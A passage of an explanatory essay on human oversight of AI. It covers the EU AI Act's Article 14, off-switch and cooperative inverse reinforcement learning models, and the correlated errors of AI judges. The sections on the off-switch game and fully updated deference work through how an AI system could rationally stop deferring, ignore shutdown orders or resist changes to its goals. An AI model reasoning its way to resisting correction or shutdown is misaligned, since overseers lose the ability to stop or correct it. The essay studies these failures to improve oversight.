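which is positive when s is above 43%. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the trials' unaided groups had already got worse through using AI. If they had lost the full 6.0 points, AI would improve on the original standard by only 2.1 points, and it would have to be available 74% of the time to break even. In the Polish clinics, detection with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

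The calculation covers working software and missing software, but not software that makes mistakes a doctor needs skill to notice. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about the hope that training on human preferences will produce systems that no longer need oversight. That training relies on people's approval, so it cannot show that oversight is unnecessary unless someone checks the approvals against an independent standard.

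### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. Most content moderation software and coding agents are not in this category. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

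The article is mainly addressed to the companies that build these systems. They must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene or stop the system.

Under the original Act, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 already binds a particular system depends on the final terms of that amendment.

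Article 14 does not require overseers to catch a set share of errors or to practise without AI. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, a fit state of mind and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mostly with power and knowledge. A company could give an overseer clear explanations and a stop button, then assign them so many cases that they rarely use either. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a much harder test.

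## Why a system that has learned from corrections may stop deferring

An overseer can use a stop button only if the system lets them. In most current products, the system has little choice because the software around it decides which cases go to a person. AI safety researchers have modeled more capable systems that could choose whether to defer. In these models, a system can have a good reason to accept corrections at first but lose that reason as it learns from them.

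### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants only what is best for one person. It is considering an action whose value to that person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
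- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting for that person's decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, while acting without waiting is worth E[U].

To compare them, let G be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Let L be the expected loss from the cases where it is harmful, P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. Acting is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because the person prevents all the losses. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is

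Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

The benefit of waiting for the human's decision is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be harmful. Suppose the action's value, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Then the expected gain, G, is 6 and the expected loss, L, is 4. Acting is worth G − L = 2, while waiting is worth 6 if the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is harmful, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

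The robot's incentive to wait comes from what the person knows. If the switch went off at random, say because of lightning, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. The incentive also shrinks as the robot learns. Once the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so waiting is better by only 0.1.

### When the person makes mistakes

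That small advantage disappears if the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether the action is good or harmful. For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting is then worth 0.95 × 9.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 9.4. Acting is still worth 9.8, so the robot does better by not asking.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the two kinds of mistake to have different rates. If the person stops a good action with probability f and allows a harmful one with probability m, waiting beats acting when

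(1 − m)L > fG.

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit they block. For the confident robot, G is 9.9 and L is only 0.1, so nearly all the value lost to a 5% error rate comes from good actions that the person wrongly stops. If the reviewer approves everything (f = 0, m = 1), the robot does equally well whether or not it asks. Any drawback to asking, even a short delay, would then make acting alone the better choice.

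In the next table, f and m are equal. The last two rows use an example in which a robot assistant decides whether to book an expensive hotel. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

| Robot's belief about U | Acting | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 5% of the time | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
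|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −10 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| +10 with probability 0.99, otherwise −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| Anywhere from −40 to 60, equally likely | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90, equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 1.2% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Mozannar and Sontag use the same comparison in their rule for handing cases to an expert.

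Corrections and approvals can quickly take a robot past this point. Suppose the same action comes up repeatedly, and each of the person's answers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A robot that starts out 60% sure the action is good becomes 96.6% sure after one approval. It is now less likely to be wrong than the person, so it does better to make the next decision alone. If it asked and the person refused, its confidence would fall back to 60%. Acting would still be worth 2 and switching off 0, so the robot would act despite the refusal.

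Neth uses a similar case to separate learning from deferring. A robot that maximises expected value never expects to do worse by hearing a free answer if it can then choose any action. Deferring means doing what the answer says, so the robot can no longer act against it. In the last row of the table, with a 2% error rate, deferring is worth 39.7, while listening and then choosing is worth 40 because the robot would book the hotel whatever the person said.

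Some robots might even avoid human input. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally avoid evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. A designer could have good reasons to build such a cautious agent without realising that its caution weakens the argument for deference.

#### Which mistakes people make

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a fallible person, but assume mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows the action is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β means a less reliable person. Someone who errs 5% of the time when 10 units are at stake would err 43% of the time over 1 unit, and about once in 7,000 decisions over 30 units. This is a reasonable description of someone choosing a hotel, but not of the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who approved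 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which would be safer without an off switch within the toddler's reach. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot very unsure of itself. In the paper's simulations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

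#### When the person knows less than the robot

Even a perfectly rational person can be a poor judge of an action if the robot has information they lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has a program that will delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

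| | Program for old version | Program for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide from the version number alone. Their best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair can raise that average to 7/4 if the assistant runs old-version programs without asking, since these can do little harm, and asks only about new-version ones.

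If the assistant could tell the person which program it had, always asking would again be best, with a value of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person only somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. A reviewer who sees only a summary of an agent's plan is in a similar position to the person who knows only the version number.

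### Inferring what people want from their orders

A robot that obeys every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares this robot with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. At each step, the person orders an action. The second robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an action, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

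If the best robot of this kind has the right model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one at every step. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. As the robot learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best. People who make more mistakes gain more from the robot in the end, but their orders are noisier, so it takes longer to learn from them.

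The robot that infers preferences can do worse than the obedient one if its model of the person is wrong. Suppose someone orders a robot car to take the faster of two routes on 80 trips and the slower one on 20. If they always want the faster route and sometimes press the wrong button, the robot that infers preferences will take the faster route every time and get all 100 trips right, compared with 80 for the obedient robot. But if they get carsick and chose the slower route on those 20 trips because the faster one was full of bends, a robot whose model includes speed but not bends will treat the 20 orders as mistakes and make the person ill. In that case, the obedient robot gets all 100 trips right and the other gets 80.

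Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but still learned to outperform the obedient one. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

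The researchers also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it checks whether a preference estimate based on that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. With a good model, it nearly always would. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model cannot represent what the person wants, so the robot remains obedient. In the simulations, this test prevented much of the loss that missing features would otherwise have caused, and robots with complete models lost little from it after the first ten orders.

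### Errors that the robot cannot learn its way out of

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the thing that is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.)

In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ.

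If the person tells the robot to shut down, it continues, because it calculates that shutting down would lose at least 2 units. The robot may be very uncertain about θ and still ignore the instruction. A disaster that loses 50 units occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The rest of the game cannot make up for that, since no one can gain more than 2.

One repair Carey considers is to program the robot to obey every shutdown instruction without weighing it up. The person can then order the safe action, followed by shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and gains 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but obeys the second, so the average gain is 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid receiving the shutdown instruction, because a faulty robot that can avoid it will.

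Rewarding the robot for shutting down may lead a working robot to shut down when it should be helping. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown is also fragile. In Carey's version, the person can still stop the faulty robot if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but not if the robot gains slightly, for example by reusing the button's parts.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remains true, but it assumes that the robot is using the right description of its goal, and a stop button is most useful when that assumption is false.

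### Fully updated deference

In the basic off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting for their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

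Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is the right one and has begun to pursue the first. Its programmers reach for the off switch, and it concludes that the first goal was wrong. The other two now seem equally likely. It believes that people know the right goal and will pursue it reasonably well by themselves. With invented values, its options might look like this:

| Option | Expected value by the AI's own estimate |
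|---|---|
| Continue with the first goal | 0 |
| Switch to the second goal | 50 |
| Switch to the third goal | 50 |
| Pursue a compromise between the second and third | 60 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 100 |

The option in the last row changes the AI's decision. Without it, the AI would agree to shut down, even though it thinks people are less capable than it is. An AI that expects to learn the answer later has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

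If one of the three goals is what people want, the AI may be right to continue. But if all three are wrong, the AI will study people carefully, settle on whichever wrong goal fits best, and resist being stopped for the same reason as before. It would also resist changes to the rule it uses to learn goals, since a different rule would lead it away from the result it expects to reach.

Arbital discusses whether designers could keep the AI deferring by making it believe that it cannot learn any more. The difficulty is that the AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the right goal, which means it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer. And if it has some uncertainty that no evidence could resolve, it will pursue the average of the remaining possibilities as though that were a fixed goal.

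### Is the problem deference or bad beliefs?

Researchers who favour building uncertainty into AI systems reply that Arbital's example depends on giving the true goal zero probability. If the AI instead considers the true goal possible and reasons well, but refuses to shut down because it thinks it can do better than people, it is probably right, and people should be glad it refused. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its beliefs. On this view, fully updated deference combines the familiar problems of choosing a suitable starting belief and keeping a powerful system's beliefs accurate when competition rewards capability more than accuracy.

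On this reply, an AI with nothing left to learn has no reason to defer, but it need not have learned the wrong goal. Critics answer that a wrong goal is the realistic assumption. Many researchers wanted AI systems to accept correction because they doubted that anyone could write a learning rule that reaches the right goal. Uncertainty does not solve that problem if it produces deference only when the rule is already right.

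The reply also needs more than a non-zero probability for the truth, because the corrections must help the robot tell the true explanation from the false one. In the car example, a robot whose model includes bends might consider two explanations for the orders to avoid them: bends make the person ill, which is true, or the person has an irrational fear of bends and would be happier on the faster road. Both explanations predict the same orders and protests, so if the robot starts out 90% sure that the fear is irrational, it will still be 90% sure after 1,000 trips. If the faster road is worth +10 when the fear is irrational and −10 when it isn't, taking it has an expected value of 8. Asking is worth nothing, because the robot already knows that the person will say no.

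There are still grounds for optimism, because the AI's learning might stay far from complete for a long time and give it reasons to keep deferring. Research on how people think and make mistakes might also advance fast enough to keep the learning rules adequate. The critics grant that either is possible, and that an AI might even learn from people that they want it to accept correction. But it would then defer because of the goal it had learned, and would not need to be uncertain.

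Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the same question in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell objected that a sensible starting belief should never rule out the truth, and that a goal only 0.1% worse than the true one could still leave people far better off than their own efforts would. He also argued that the AI would ask before continuing to observe people, unless it was sure this was harmless.

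Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values, so Russell's 0.1% was much too hopeful. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky and Russell disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

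Neth's example supports part of Yudkowsky's case without assuming that the robot has ruled out the truth. A small chance of a misleading answer is enough to stop a confident robot from deferring, and whether it is too confident depends on its starting belief. The off-switch game originally appealed to designers because they would not have to specify human values correctly. They may instead have to specify a good starting belief about those values, which could be just as hard.

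### Who makes the choice today

These models assume that a system has an explicit belief about what people value and updates it with new evidence. Language models trained on human feedback do not obviously have such a belief. A reward model scores each answer but does not separately estimate how likely the whole scale is to be wrong. Astral Codex Ten points out that ordinary training has no natural place to insert uncertainty about values. Russell replied that this is true of deep learning but not of all AI, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program directly.

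Another assumption of the models is that the system chooses whether to defer. Some systems make a limited version of this choice. The agent in UniIntervene++ can learn to call on its software helpers less often without any belief about human values, and a coding agent can decide whether to ask its user a question. But at Pinterest, the company sets the threshold that determines which posts people see, and in Claude Code, people chose to make an automatic approver the default. Fully updated deference does not explain those decisions.

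The organisation often makes a similar comparison. Suppose that, in the invented system that handles 10,000 cases per round, a review costs $2 and each error caught saves $100. Reviewing every case costs $20,000. Before any retraining, reviewers catch 600 errors and save $60,000. After two retrainings, they catch 150 and save $15,000, so a manager who wants to save money will stop the reviews.

The manager can also have the wrong model. The system still makes 350 errors, and better-trained reviewers who caught three-quarters of them would save about $26,000, which is more than the reviews cost. A manager who relies only on the correction log, which shows 150 errors, will never consider better training. Like the robot whose model left out bends, the manager would be using corrections to decide that corrections are no longer worth having. The manager's mistake is easier to fix, because the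 company can pay for an independent check of the cases and bring the reviewers back if the check finds the missing errors.

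## Whether a judge trained on human judgments can check independently

An AI judge trained on the judgments of the company's own reviewers would be a cheap way to make such a check. But to add anything, it would have to catch errors that the reviewers miss. It is less independent the more often it misses the same errors they do.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. The first checker misses 100. How many of those the second catches depends on φ, the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the two sets of misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

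p² + φp(1 − p),

where p is each checker's miss rate. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap.

| Correlation (φ) | Errors both miss | Caught by the second, out of the first's 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

In every row the second checker catches 90% of errors when tested alone, so we can't tell from its accuracy how much it adds. A weaker checker can be more useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. For example, if such a checker missed 30% of errors, the pair would miss 3%, compared with 5.5% in the middle row.

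A checker can also be too weak to help. This was true of the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, even though their misses had a correlation of only about 0.09 with the automatic approver's.

### How a judge comes to share errors

Suppose people rate answers to health questions. They prefer answers that cite a study, but they seldom look the study up. A judge trained on their ratings will learn to reward citations, including invented ones.

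If the developer also trained the system that writes the answers on those ratings, that system will have learned to supply citations. It will then tend to make the error that the judge cannot detect, and optimising it against the judge's scores will strengthen that tendency.

The judge and the system may also be built on similar base models, which were trained on much of the same text. If that text repeats a myth about a drug, the system may state the myth and the judge may mark it as correct, even if no rater saw an answer about that drug.

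*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that had also helped to train the models they judged. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set. The three large models then judged the small models against each other. A small model that won 60% of comparisons when its own teacher was judging and 40% when another teacher was would have a bias score of 20%, because 60 is 20% above the average of 50.

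For one small model, the score averaged 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, but about zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. Much of the bias seems to come from the answers' style, since rewriting them to remove it cut the score for one pair of teachers from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The bias was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the teachers supplied preferences between answers instead of answers to copy. This is closer to what happens when a judge and a system are trained on the same ratings, so the bias may be modest there too. However, these preferences came from the judges themselves, and human ratings might have a different effect.

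There is also good evidence that models share mistakes without any such direct link. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at four-option questions that two models both got wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The paper also used one model as a judge, with its answers in place of an answer key. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their mistakes correct whenever it had made the same ones. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

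### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For questions with k options, it is

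a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option.

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, so CAPA rises when models make the same mistake. It also counts agreement on right answers, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure restricted to errors.

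Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained some of this, because accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

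The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. This is worrying because AI judges are most likely to be relied on when models become too capable for people to check. The results are correlations, though. To show that similarity itself makes judges lenient, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

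### Tests on newer judges

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the better answer 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open-weight models. Two of the three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

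Using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three versions of Gemini (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading and small models (0.07), so a panel that mixed the two gave more independent evidence. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the three best models, because the small models were much less accurate.

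*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent judges. When nine judges from seven model families classified how two sentences were related, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

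*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered legal questions correctly less often (84.3%) than the best single model did (90.5%).

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli measures correctness against the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would count as the right answer, and the comparison could not reveal it.

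None of these experiments trained a judge on a specific group of reviewers and then measured how often it caught errors those reviewers had missed. They are strong evidence that AI judges share errors with each other and with the models they judge, but weaker evidence about how many errors a trained judge shares with its raters.

### Why high agreement with people is weak evidence

Developers often defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 2,391 comparisons labelled by experts. The judges agreed with the experts 79–85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than the raw agreement rate.

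Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance can explain only part of it. The experts could choose either answer or call a tie, so the chance of agreeing by luck is about one in three. Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, well above what any judge achieved. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of about 65%, so the judges probably did badly on ties. A buyer who saw only the 85% would not know that it includes agreement by luck and leaves out ties.

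Agreement with people's preferences is also a poor guide to whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

The main weakness of measuring agreement is that a mistake shared by the judge and the reviewers counts as a success, even after correcting for chance. In an invented set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the reviewers are wrong 100 times, and two judges each disagree with them 100 times.

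| | Disagreements where reviewers are right | Disagreements where reviewers are wrong | Agreement with reviewers | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| Judge B | 0 | 100 | 90% | 100% |

Judge A repeats all of the reviewers' mistakes and adds 100 of its own, while Judge B catches every mistake. If the reviewers and both judges say yes half the time, the judges also have the same kappa, 0.8. A judge that always agreed with the reviewers would score higher than either, but it would catch none of their mistakes.

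### When a judge exceeds its raters

A trained judge can come closer to Judge B than one might expect, because some human mistakes are random. Suppose it learns from 25 labels on nearly identical cases, each from a person with an independent 80% chance of being right. If it learns the majority answer, it will be right more than 99.9% of the time. It will also apply what it has learned consistently over thousands of cases, when a person would tire.

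Averaging does not help with mistakes that most people make. If a case is misleading enough that each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 25 will be right about 15% of the time, and adding more labels will lower that further. A consistent judge can also repeat the same fault. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

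Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one, show that a student can correct more than random noise. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the best-known result, from 2023, in which GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's labels and outperformed it. Goel and colleagues ran similar experiments with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 tasks:

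| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that its teacher got wrong but a strong model trained on correct labels got right. It seems to have used the teacher's labels to work out the task, then relied on its own knowledge. The gains were larger when the teacher and student had made different mistakes to begin with, so a judge that already resembles its teacher has less to gain.

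According to one explanation, described in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), students improve on their teachers when they cannot reproduce the teachers' mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this exact for a simple linear student. It splits the teacher's average squared error into a part I that the student can imitate and a part F that it cannot. The student's error is I + A, where A is the error it would make even with perfect labels, so it beats its teacher only if F is greater than A. In one of the paper's examples, teachers with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 if it cannot imitate their largest mistakes and 6 if it can.

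Human teachers call for caution because a judge may learn some of their errors. It is unlikely to learn from a rater clicking the wrong button by accident. But it may easily learn the habit of trusting an answer because it has a citation, since a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can probably represent that habit. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly use the mistakes of small models, which could be harder for a strong model to imitate than human mistakes.

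A student's gains over its teacher can also disappear when the data changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preference labels from much smaller models. One student was 0.33 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on the kind of data it had learned from, but 2.61 points less accurate on another dataset about helpfulness, despite a method designed to help it transfer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) also found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left students worse than their teachers on unfamiliar data. A judge faces this kind of change whenever developers retrain the system it checks.

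### Telling improvement from shared error

A judge can be more accurate than its raters and still share many of their errors. To find out, a company needs correct answers from outside the rating process, both for cases where the judge and reviewers disagree and for a random sample of those where they agree. With 1,000 invented cases, the results might suggest these totals:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
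|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right | 850 | 30 |
| Reviewers wrong | 70 | 50 |

The judge makes 80 errors, fewer than the reviewers' 120. As a second checker, it catches 70 of the reviewers' errors, or 58%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.46. If the company had examined only the 100 disagreements, it would have found the 70 errors that the judge caught and none of the 50 that both made, and could have concluded that the judge caught every reviewer error.

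Other versions of the judge can help explain those 50 shared errors. If the base model judged these cases correctly before it was trained on the ratings, the judge probably learned the mistake from them. If a version trained on correct labels still gets them wrong, the base model is a more likely cause.

More unlabelled cases cannot replace the correct answers. Li and Cai describe two situations with the same teacher labels and the same student outputs, but a student is better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ, but not which errors they share.

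A modest number of correct labels can reveal a lot, but an AI judge can reduce the number needed only so far. Li and colleagues used held-out human labels to adjust a judge that favoured its own students, which reduced their measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose how to combine judges' votes, but warn that a consistent bias in such labels could distort estimates of how much errors overlap. More verdicts from the people who rated the health answers would have that bias because they would still trust the citations, so someone would have to look up the studies.

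## Keeping some human judgments out of training

Suppose the company pays pharmacists to look up the studies cited in 1,000 health answers. They find invented citations that the raters had trusted, so the pharmacists' verdicts are far better than the ratings. The company could train its judge on these verdicts, which might teach it to stop relying on citations, or set them aside to measure how often the judge is wrong, but it can't use the same verdicts for both.

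### Why a test stops working after training

A judge trained on the pharmacists' verdicts will probably do well on those 1,000 answers. It has to be tested on other answers to find out whether it learned something general about false citations or just memorised which of these are false.

Developers can also spoil a test set without training a model on it. Anthropic may have done this by tuning its approver on the 52 cases it used to report the miss rate. Using a test set to choose between versions can also spoil it. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a judge, each right 80% of the time, on the same 400 cases. Chance typically moves a score by about 2 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best version will score about 85% but still be right only 80% of the time on new cases. With 10,000 test cases, the best version would score about 81%, so a large set is much harder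 to spoil this way.

### How repeated testing wears out a separate set

In machine learning, a holdout is a set of cases kept out of training. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied what happens when people test on the same holdout repeatedly and let each result influence what they try next (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015).

In one simulation, an analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. Each case had 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training set and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set. A simple classifier built from 500 of these features was right over 63% of the time on both sets.

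By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 features pass the analyst's check in both sets. Each is only weakly correlated with the labels, averaging about 0.015 in the holdout, but together they are enough to produce the 63%. The analyst used the holdout only to confirm correlations found in the training data, which seems like good practice. A team does much the same thing when it checks every new filter, threshold and prompt against the same human verdicts.

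*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) warns that a company's internal benchmark for testing improvements can become unreliable in this way. It also happens in machine-learning competitions, where the organisers keep the holdout secret but publish scores. Competitors adjust their models in response to the scores, which can then keep rising after true performance has stopped improving.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the developer and the holdout:

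1. The developer submits something to measure, such as a new version's accuracy.
2. The algorithm measures it on both the training set and the holdout.
3. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, so the developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
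5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer learns very little about any single holdout case and can't easily tune a system to fit the holdout set. When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout on the random data, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the truth. In another simulation, where 20 features were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

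The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only with roughly the square of its size. The settings in the simulations were also looser than the proof requires. Thresholdout protects only against overfitting, so the holdout will still give the wrong result if the pharmacists made mistakes or if users now ask about drugs that did not exist when the company collected the answers.

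### What a small audit can rule out

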